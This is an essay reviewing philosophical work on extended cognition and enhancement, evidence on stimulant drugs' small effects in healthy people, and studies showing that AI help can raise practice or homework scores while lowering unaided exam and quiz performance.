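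*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the term "midtended cognition" for the middle ground between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects. A writer who accepts half of a sentence that software suggests, and then continues in the same direction, may be an example. The term does not settle how much of the sentence to credit to her.

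In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model's mind, if it has one, extends into a store of text as Otto's extends into the notebook. Their question was about the model's mind rather than the user's. They connected an OpenAI language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words in all, and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

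They concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. One difficulty was that the model could answer some questions about Clark's philosophy fairly well without the store, while Otto needs his notebook. Another was that the separate program, not the model, starts the search, whereas Otto opens the notebook himself. In this respect, a person who asks a chatbot a question is more like Otto, and one whose word processor completes her sentences unasked is more like Digital Andy.

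In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) criticise Hernández-Orallo and Vold for assuming that every extension of the mind enhances it. They also reject the assumption that autonomous systems cannot extend a mind. In their account, an AI system can form part of a person's thinking, complement it or substitute for it. If they are right, a chatbot could meet every condition of the extended mind argument, so that its reasoning belongs to the student, and still leave her no better off.

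### Changing the person or only the result

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) draw on the literature on enhancement. They define human enhancement as a technological intervention that either improves a person's functioning beyond what is "normal" or gives the person a capability that normal humans lack. Some therapies also fit this definition, and the paper calls them "therapeutic enhancements". One of its examples is a device that lets a paralysed patient control a computer by thought. The device restores the ordinary ability to use a computer by giving the patient an ability that almost nobody has.

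They also describe a common contrast between enhancements and useful tools. An enhancement produces better results by altering a person's physical or mental functioning. A calculator gives the right answer to a long multiplication without improving the user's mathematics, because the user no longer has to do the reasoning. They suspect that most near-term AI help with decisions will be like the calculator.

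Erler and Müller use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" so that they can discuss AI help with thinking without settling whether it is enhancement. The term covers improvements in decision-making and mental performance, whether or not the person's functioning has changed. Their examples include software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis and "robo-advisors" that help people plan their finances. Unlike Bostrom and Sandberg, they accept that an enhancement can improve only a narrow ability, so better clinical judgement could count.

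The broader term covers both a tutor and a ghostwriter. Erler and Müller recognise that the difference matters. They think augmentation that falls short of enhancement is more exposed to the worry that people's own abilities will waste away. They answer this worry with the case of Theodore, who wants to invest his savings but doesn't want to learn how. He can sensibly leave the decisions to an adviser, human or artificial, and accept that he will never become a good investor. They find this answer less convincing for moral decisions, because someone who could only repeat a machine's reasons for a serious moral choice would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

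Other philosophers have proposed a "Socratic" AI adviser that prompts users to work out sounder moral opinions for themselves instead of handing them conclusions. If it succeeded, users would reason better even after closing the program, so their own functioning would have changed. The distinction between enhancements and tools therefore doesn't depend on whether the device is inside the body. A chatbot that serves as a tool when it writes a student's essay can be closer to an enhancement when it makes her defend her argument.

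Nyholm gives a clear example of a result that improves while the person does not. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nyholm supposes for the sake of argument that this employee barely understood the game. A spectator who didn't know about the program would have thought he was the strongest player in the world.

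Nyholm suggests that the man only behaved as if he were enhanced, and considers praise as a test of whether he was. People usually earn praise through effort, talent or sacrifice, and following AlphaGo's instructions required none of these. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition* raises a similar worry about education, where generative AI may leave learners with no credit. But praise is an indirect measure of ability. A patient who regains her speech because of a drug has done nothing praiseworthy, yet she can still speak. A simpler test would be how well the man plays without AlphaGo.

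Without AlphaGo, he would lose every game. AlphaGo did the work for him, so his case is one of substitution, a third possibility beside therapy and enhancement. Substitution can happen to sick and healthy people alike. It is also compatible with the extended mind, because Otto's notebook may be part of Otto and still do the work that his memory no longer does.

### One writing tool and four users

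Suppose four people use an AI tool for several months to turn rough notes into finished prose: a person with aphasia (a loss of language that often follows a stroke), a student with dyslexia (a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling), an average student, and an expert writer. To classify the help as therapy or enhancement, we need to know how well each person wrote before using the tool, how much they improve with it, and how much of that improvement remains without it.

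The scores below are invented, and the average student's scores come from the earlier example. Most adults would score between 50 and 70 on this test. The last column compares each user with similar people who did not use the tool.

| User | Before | With the tool | Later, without it | Similar people, later | Carry-over effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with aphasia | 20 | 60 | 35 | 30 | +5 |
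| Student with dyslexia | 40 | 75 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Average student | 60 | 85 | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| Expert | 90 | 95 | 94 | 91 | +3 |

Whether help is therapy or enhancement depends on where the person starts. The person with aphasia and the student with dyslexia both have an impairment that puts them below the typical range, so help that improved their own writing would be therapy, at least until they reached that range. The average student and the expert have no such impairment, so any improvement in their own writing would be enhancement.

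The gain with the tool does little to classify anyone. All four users gain, and the expert, whose own writing improves, gains least.

Therapy and enhancement differ from substitution in what the person can do without the tool. The person with aphasia scores 5 points higher than similar patients, perhaps because she reads the tool's suggestions aloud and then tries to write the words herself, and for her the help is therapy. The expert may compare each of her drafts with the tool's version and learn from the differences, and for her the help is enhancement. By Bostrom and Sandberg's stricter standard it would not be cognitive enhancement, because writing is a skill and not a core capacity. Both students have let the tool write for them, which is substitution. Their results might have been different if they had used it as the expert did.

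The student with dyslexia shows why substitution is not always a fault. Her tool is assistive technology, which people use to do things that an impairment makes difficult. Health services buy wheelchairs because people need to get about, even though a wheelchair does not strengthen anyone's legs. In a history exam, the examiners want to know what the student understands about history, and the tool lets her show them. In a lesson meant to improve her spelling, the 5 lost points are a reason to put the tool away. If the carry-over effect for the person with aphasia were zero, her tool would no longer be restoring her language, but she would still have a strong claim to the tool.

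With the tool, the student with dyslexia scores 75, which is above the typical range. In *From assistive to enhancing technology* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2018), Minerva and Giubilini expect assistive technologies to give people, especially those with disabilities, abilities beyond natural human limits, and they argue that this is morally acceptable and even desirable. Their argument answers one objection to her score, that the tool should only bring her level with her classmates. But her classmates still have a complaint if they have to write without help and the exam ranks students against one another.

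A believer in the extended mind might object that the tool is part of the student, so testing her without it leaves out part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. The objection has some force for the student with dyslexia if she will have the tool for the rest of her life, but less for someone whose employer forbids the tool or who can't tell when its prose is wrong. Clark and Chalmers also concede that the abilities a person can carry anywhere are of interest in their own right, and the later score measures those abilities.

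The classification is less precise than the scores it is based on. If the average student had gained 25 points with the tool and scored 1 point above her classmates when working without it, this would no longer count as substitution under the definition, even though nearly all of her gain would still depend on having the tool. The carry-over effect can also change with time. Someone in the first months after a stroke may recover language by practising, and a tool that spares her the practice could harm her. Years later, when further recovery is unlikely, the same tool might do her no harm.

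## What stimulant drugs do to the thinking of healthy people

Researchers who have compared stimulant drugs with a placebo (a dummy pill) in healthy volunteers have mostly found small gains on some laboratory tests and none on others. On harder problems, people on the drugs tend to work longer, but the extra work does not reliably improve the result. Much of the argument about enhancement nevertheless assumes that stimulants help healthy people think better.

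Most of these experiments use methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil or caffeine. Methylphenidate slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers, so more of each stays active. Amphetamine does the same and makes nerve cells release more dopamine. Researchers are less sure how modafinil works. Doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that makes people drowsy.

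### Effects by type of task

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of healthy, rested adults who took modafinil, methylphenidate or d-amphetamine, a common form of amphetamine. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

Standardised mean difference = (mean score on the drug − mean score on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

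The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. On a scale like that of IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.2 would be 3 points. In the table, † marks statistically significant effects, which chance alone would rarely produce.

| Type of task | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | d-Amphetamine |
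|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.12† | 0.21† | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43† | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42† | 1.08 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Inhibitory control (holding back a wrong response) | 0.27 | 0.27† | 0.21 |
| Updating (replacing old items in working memory) | 0.28† | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
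| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations would lift an average person above about 67% of people on placebo. Modafinil's overall effect of 0.12 would lift the same person above only about 55%. That effect was significantly below 0.2, which Roberts and colleagues had chosen as the smallest effect of interest.

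The two largest numbers in the table are the least reliable. Only two or three studies of d-amphetamine measured attention, and their results differed so much that the true effect on sustained attention could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.40 to 2.55. Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine does not improve cognition, but their figures fit a small benefit at least as well as no benefit. Their overall estimate for the drug is 0.21, the same as for methylphenidate, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.47.

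*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants. The drugs had an effect size of 0.45 on memory after a delay and 0.20 on memory soon after learning, but no significant effect on working memory. A 2010 meta-analysis led by the psychiatrist Dimitris Repantis had put methylphenidate's effect on memory much higher, at 1.4, according to *Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015). In a 2016 meta-analysis by Marraccini and others, stimulants slightly improved accuracy on tests of processing speed but had no significant effect on planning or decision-making.

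Even the small estimated effects may be too high. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that did not report usable figures, and many of those had found no effect. The result for methylphenidate and inhibitory control is also no longer significant if any one of four studies is removed. The analysis covers only single doses, mostly in people in their twenties, so it can't show what happens to a student who takes the drug every day for a term.

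The strongest evidence that modafinil helps healthy people comes from difficult tests. Battleday and Brem (2015) reviewed the research in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* and concluded that the drug probably improves executive functions, such as planning and self-control, and that its benefits are more consistent on complex tasks. Müller and others report in *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* that volunteers on modafinil did better at the hardest stages of computerised tests of memory and planning. However, Mihailov and Savulescu (2018) report in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* that most of the studies Battleday and Brem reviewed found no effect on problem-solving, and that a few found the drug impaired creative thinking.

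The benefit is clearer in tired people. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, modafinil and caffeine both kept reaction times shorter through the night than placebo did. Like the jet-lagged traveller, the crew were only getting back to normal. A nap may help more, since Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that naps maintain performance during sleep loss better than modafinil or amphetamine.

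### A trial of three stimulants

Few experiments have compared several stimulants on the same set of tests. For *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues randomly assigned 48 healthy men aged 21 to 36 to three equal groups. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate, another 200 mg of modafinil, and the third 200 mg of caffeine, roughly the amount in two cups of coffee. Each man took his group's drug on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart, and neither he nor the researchers knew which was which.

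Testing began 90 minutes after the men took the capsule. They learned a list of 72 words, solved logic puzzles, connected numbered dots, repeated digits backwards, thought of unusual uses for objects and responded to a signal as fast as they could. A researcher phoned the next day to ask which words they still remembered.

With 45 statistical comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Three results remained significant. A day after taking methylphenidate, the men remembered about 21 of the 72 words, compared with 14 after the placebo, and they had felt less tired during the session. Caffeine shortened the average reaction time from 403 to 390 milliseconds. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure.

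The word test is the closest this research comes to a positive carry-over effect. The men learned the words on methylphenidate but recalled them a day later, when a single dose of that size should mostly have worn off. They kept more of what they learned, but this doesn't mean they had become better at learning. The drug had no significant effect on next-day memory for a second list, which the men heard through headphones.

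Each group had only 16 men, and Repantis and colleagues say the trial was too small to rule out slight effects. But they argue that the benefit should be at least moderate to justify the risks, because healthy people have no symptoms for a stimulant to relieve. After taking one of the drugs, some of the men reported headaches, restlessness or trouble sleeping.

### Slower chess

Chess is closer than word recall to the work people hope to do better with a pill, because it requires planning and judgement. The result is also easy to score. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) tested 39 male players on four days each. On each day, a player took two doses of either modafinil (200 mg per dose), methylphenidate (20 mg), caffeine (200 mg) or a placebo. He then played twenty games in two sessions against the program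 Fritz 12, which the researchers had adjusted to his strength. He had 15 minutes for all his moves in a game.

All three drugs made the players slower. Players spent an average of 9 minutes 13 seconds on a game, compared with 7 minutes 17 seconds on placebo, according to Learning & the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, a blog post for teachers. They also ran out of time more often, which means losing the game. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs did not significantly change the players' results.

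The researchers then removed the 183 games that players had lost on time. In the remaining 2,876, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo, but not on caffeine. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from a European scientific society, puts the gain at about 0.05 points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. That is about the advantage of always playing White, the side that moves first. Reports of a 15% improvement describe the same trial. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, gives that figure for modafinil after an adjustment for time. It is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 50% of the available points to about 57%.

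Excluding the games lost on time makes the drugs look better than they were, because those losses were real and the drugs made them more common. The excluded games may also have contained many of the hardest positions, since players are likely to think for too long in those. If so, the researchers removed more hard games from the drug days than from the placebo days.

Klaus Lieb, who led the trial with Franke, told McClain that the games had been too quick and that future studies should use longer ones. A drug that makes people think longer could well help in a four-hour game, but it would do so by changing how players use their time. The researchers wrote that such drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit".

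People disagree about what to call this. Franke says in Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* that the players seemed able to reflect more deeply. Mihailov and Savulescu think the drugs mainly held back the urge to reply quickly, which coaches already teach beginners to resist. On that view, an elite player who knows how to use the clock would gain little. Learning & the Brain asks whether players could get the same benefit by making themselves slow down, but the trial had no group that tried this.

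### More effort on the knapsack problem

The players in the chess trial might have done better with more time. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people plenty of time to solve the knapsack problem, a hard problem in which a person has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $7 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, which is the $9 item, but then nothing else fits. The two 5 kg items together are worth $14. With ten or twelve items there are many such traps, and the solver needs a systematic method to avoid them.

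Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took one of four treatments, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. These doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. The participants then tried eight knapsack problems twice each, while the screen added up the weights and values for them. The four-minute limit on each attempt affected only about 1% of attempts.

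The researchers expected the drugs to improve performance by making people try harder, and people did try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than on placebo and moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer and made about seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as people on placebo did on the hardest.

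The extra effort did not improve people's results. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of the items they chose fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The gain in value per move fell on all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

That last measure needs care, because extra moves that don't improve the result lower the gain per move. The first full bag people put together is better evidence that they were choosing less well, because it came before most of the extra moves. On the drugs, it had fewer items in common with the best solution. Bowman and colleagues conclude that people had become less systematic and were trying combinations more at random.

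These results are evidence against the idea that stimulants would improve complex thinking if people had enough time, but they don't refute it for chess. Club players have studied how to choose a move, so they can use an extra minute to apply a method they know. Most people have no method for packing an imaginary bag, so they may just use extra time to make more guesses.

### People who start lower

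In the knapsack experiment, people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa, a pattern the group averages don't show. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck alone would not be expected to cause this reversal, since it would only bring unusually good and bad performers closer to the average on another day.

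Other studies have found a milder version of this pattern. Caviola and Faber report that methylphenidate and modafinil help low performers more than high performers, and that methylphenidate can make high performers do worse. The usual explanation is that thinking works best at a middle level of dopamine and similar chemicals, so performance plotted against that level forms an upside-down U.

An invented formula shows how this could produce a reversal. Let x be the level of the chemical, and suppose that 50 is ideal:

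Performance = 100 − (x − 50)² ÷ 25

A person with a level of 30 scores 84, and a person with a level of 50 scores 100. A drug that raises both levels by 15 moves the first person to 45, where she scores 99, and the second to 65, where she scores 91. The drug improves the first person's score and lowers the second's, so the person who scored lower without it now scores higher.

The evidence that the drugs' effect depends on starting ability is mixed. Repantis and colleagues found no such link in their trial, though most of their volunteers had high intelligence scores, which left few low performers to compare. The chess players had an average IQ of 125, according to Learning & the Brain, and some of their results still improved. In the knapsack experiment, scores on standard tests of memory and reaction time did not predict whom the drugs would help. Some of the pattern may arise because people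 who already score near the maximum have no room to improve. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, where the drug had no effect on thinking, many participants had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests.

If low performers do gain more, the benefit depends on a person's baseline ability, not on whether she has a diagnosis. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Agay and others, in which methylphenidate helped adults with poor baseline abilities whether or not they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. This supports the complaint that the line between therapy and enhancement does not separate those who benefit from those who don't. A healthy person with poor concentration may gain as much from the drug as a patient does, while one who concentrates well may be worse off with it.

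### Feeling sharper than the scores

Many students believe in the drugs even though the drugs do so little. One reason may be that they change how people feel. In the 2020 trial, methylphenidate made men less tired without improving their logic, working memory or speed. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that participants reported greater wellbeing even though they did no better on the tests.

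Some studies have asked people to judge their own performance. In 2013, Ilieva, Boland and Farah tested mixed amphetamine salts (sold as Adderall). Participants thought the drug had improved their performance more than the placebo had, although on most measures it had not. Bowman and colleagues cite this work when they contrast people's belief in stimulants with the evidence. Caviola and Faber cite a 2004 experiment by Baranski, Pigeau and others as evidence that modafinil can make people overconfident in their judgement.

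Overconfidence is most worrying in people who are short of sleep. The 2010 meta-analysis found that repeated doses of modafinil kept people awake during long periods without sleep but did not stop their thinking from getting worse, and may also have made them overconfident. A surgeon in that state would not feel the sleepiness that might otherwise have led her to stop.

### Comparing drugs with AI

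The drug experiments suggest that how much a person does is a poor guide to how well she is thinking. Someone who saw only the extra time and moves in the knapsack experiment would have thought the drugs were working. An employer could make the same mistake with AI by counting the reports or lines of code that staff produce. Feeling capable is no better a guide. AI users can be overconfident too, though they may overrate the machine's answer rather than their own reasoning.

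The largest difference between drugs and AI is who does the work. A stimulant can act on basic cognitive abilities that many skills draw on, such as attention and working memory, but much of any improvement can fail to carry over to an essay or a chess move. Mihailov and Savulescu point out that strong chess players depend on thousands of patterns stored in long-term memory, so a drug that improves another kind of memory may not help their chess at all.

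AI can supply the move itself, so its effect on results can be much greater. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference D between two ratings predicts the score the higher-rated player should expect:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gain of 0.05 points a game, from 0.50 to 0.55, is worth about 35 rating points. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a German article on doping in chess, puts the best chess programs at about 3,400 and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at 2,840. A club player rated 2,000 who copied such a program's moves would gain about 1,400 points, forty times the gain from the drug, and could expect to score 96% against Carlsen. Chess is an extreme case because the programs are far better than any human. The gain will be smaller where AI is only about as good as the person using it.

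Wessendorf also describes the Latvian grandmaster Igor Rausis, whose rating rose by more than 200 points when he was over 50. He had used a smartphone to analyse positions during play, and he lost his title. This was substitution, as with the man who placed AlphaGo's stones, because the phone's analysis replaced his own thinking. Taking modafinil would also have broken the rules of chess, but Rausis would still have worked out the moves himself.

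Research on stimulants provides little evidence about whether AI erodes skills, because stimulants, despite their risks of tolerance and addiction, do not usually take away practice. A student who takes methylphenidate and revises for three hours has still done three hours of revision, and may even remember more of it the next day. If she has a chatbot write her notes instead, she may do almost no revision.

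Low performers could also gain more than high performers from AI, but for a reason unrelated to brain chemistry. Suppose one writer would score 40 alone and another 90, and both submit a chatbot's draft that would score 75. The first gains 35 points and the second loses 15 because they submitted the same text. The better writer can avoid the loss by rejecting the draft, as long as she can tell that her own would be better.

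Caviola and Faber describe an effect of drugs that may apply more directly to AI. They imagine a group in which some members take an enhancer and the others overestimate how well it works. The others may then leave more of the work to those who took it, and the group as a whole may do worse. A team could make the same mistake with an AI system, whose speed and fluency would make it easy to overrate.

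## Learning a skill with AI help

When a chatbot does an exercise for a student, what she loses depends on the purpose of the exercise. To solve an equation herself, she has to remember a method, decide that it fits, carry it out and notice if it goes wrong. All of this gets easier with repetition, and noticing errors is especially hard to learn without making some. A finished solution can show a beginner a method she didn't know, but reading it gives her little practice in choosing or using one.

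Easy practice can teach less than difficult practice. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make people perform worse while they practise but better later on. For example, learners can test themselves instead of rereading, spread their practice over several days, or mix different types of problem so that they have to work out which method each one needs. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who had practised recalling it, but after a week the students who had practised recall remembered more.

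*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of Chinese schoolchildren, uses research on self-testing to explain why homework matters. Homework is a form of self-testing, which improves learning much more than the same time spent on most other kinds of study.

Not every difficulty is desirable. Someone who has no idea how to begin a problem can struggle for an hour and learn nothing. So AI help may do good or harm, depending on which difficulty it removes. Learners are poor judges of this. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study led by Louis Deslauriers, in which students took the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less.

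### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

In the best-known experiment on AI and learning, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics in the autumn of 2023. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and the journal PNAS published them in 2025.

The students, in about fifty classes, had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

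The groups differed only during the practice period. One group of classes had textbooks and notes. Another had laptops with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 that usually gave a solution when asked. The third had a guided tutor based on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes, and a direction to offer hints without revealing the answer.

In practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students with textbooks, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored about the same. The table shows the marks behind these percentages, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They are out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

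| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | Carry-over effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 |

The 17% loss is 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the convention used for the drug trials but a lot to lose in part of one lesson. The tutor's carry-over effect was indistinguishable from zero. The textbook group had also been practising, so students with the tutor learned about as much as they would have from ordinary practice, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high.

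Bastani and colleagues conclude that most students with the plain chatbot were copying its answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered students' practice scores. If it had also taught them wrong methods, its errors of logic should have lowered their scores on the matching exam problems, but these errors had no clear effect there. Students also missed arithmetic errors that they knew enough to catch. Their most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, whereas students with the tutor increasingly offered their own attempts.

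Like people on Adderall, the students could not reliably judge how well they were doing. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

A chatbot today would make far fewer mistakes, so it would probably raise practice scores by more. It is less clear whether it would do as much harm. For problems the plain chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 marks, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss. The tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, because it had the right answers and withheld them, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The exam also came straight after practice, so the results are little evidence of what the students remembered a month later.

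### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work have different reasons to use AI, because their employers usually want the finished product. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. All the programmers used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio before. Both researchers did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

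Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The researchers recorded everyone's screens because in an early trial run, about a third of the people told to work without AI had used it anyway.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in the Turkish experiment, and was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference in time was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

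The debugging result makes sense given how the two groups worked. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the ideas the quiz tested. These errors look like desirable difficulties. Fixing a misspelled variable name, by contrast, teaches a programmer almost nothing about Trio.

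Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
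| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table is a weak basis for advice. Each row covers only two to seven people, so one unusual programmer could change an average a great deal. Programmers weren't assigned to these patterns, so those who asked about concepts might have scored well anyway. Most of the "good" patterns also scored no higher than the 67% average for working without AI. Only the last row, which covers two people, is clearly higher.

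The comparison between the main groups is sounder, because the researchers assigned programmers to those groups at random. But it covers about an hour of learning, and the programmers did not need to know Trio for a job afterwards. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, which require even less from the user than a chat assistant does, but they expect agents to have a worse effect on learning.

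### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues followed a much larger group for much longer, using 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China. The records include each student's weekly homework marks, time spent on homework, and monthly closed-book exam results. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. Around 80% had used it by then, compared with almost none in 2022.

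Since the students chose for themselves whether and when to use AI, the researchers relied on a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how two groups' scores change over the same period:

Effect = (change among students who started using AI) − (change among students who never did)

Suppose both groups average 100 at first. Six months later the AI users average 83, and the others average 103 because the exam was a little easier.

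Effect = (83 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −20

Looking only at the AI users would show a fall of 17 and miss the benefit they should have had from the easier exam. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally and any constant difference between them. Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for students who started in different months, then averaged the results.

Six months after students began to use AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would have been without it, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their scores on the monthly exams were 20% lower, which a teacher who saw only the homework would have missed.

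Scores on the entrance exams for senior high school and college fell more slowly. AI users who took these exams in June 2025 scored about 7% lower overall, but those who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the senior high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. This delay would be expected if AI use had weakened learning, because the exams cover several years of work and recent adopters had learned most of it before they started using AI. If this explanation is right, experiments that last a day or a week will miss much of the harm.

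Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5% on the monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. The third of students with the highest earlier scores lost 24%, compared with 16% for the lowest third. The subject with the smallest loss was Chinese, at 9%.

How students used their homework time seems to have mattered most. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing their homework faster than even the quickest students without AI. They got high homework marks but did badly in exams. Users who still spent as long on homework as students without AI had only small losses, and their earlier scores had been about average, so they weren't just better students. Strömberg and colleagues caution that something other than the extra time may have protected these users, such as closer supervision by their parents or better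 ways of learning with AI.

The study has weaknesses that its large sample does not fix. It relied on students' memory of when they first used AI, although teachers told them to look up the date they registered. If many students had given dates that were too late, their scores should have begun to fall before those dates, but they did not. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower than it was.

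A harder problem is the assumption of parallel trends, that the AI users' scores would have moved in step with the other students' scores if they had never used AI. The two groups did move together in the months before adoption, with average exam scores only about 0.2% apart, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. A student who loses interest in school might start using AI for her homework and stop revising in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in their data saw their scores fall by more than 20% within six months without using AI. Ordinary slumps could therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. The evidence is weaker for the entrance exams, because each student took them only once or twice and the researchers could not check for earlier trends in the same way.

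The size of the effect is also puzzling. Students saved two or three hours of homework a week, only 5% or 6% of their study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. The researchers suspect that the same students also used AI for other schoolwork and got less out of lessons because they arrived less prepared. They point out that their results resemble the Turkish ones in percentage terms, with mathematics scores falling by 22% in China and 17% in Turkey. But marks varied much more in the Turkish exams, so the Chinese fall is about 0.84 standard deviations and the Turkish one about 0.2. The percentages therefore make the two studies look more alike than they are, although months of use could well do four times as much damage as a single session.

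The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Students or teachers may be learning to cope, but a 16% loss is still large.

### When help leaves people better

Other researchers have found that people do better work after using AI, even when they no longer have it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business, the study covered 5,179 agents, and their productivity rose. The suggestions led less skilled agents to write more like highly skilled ones. Shen and Tamkin report that the agents solved 15% more problems on average.

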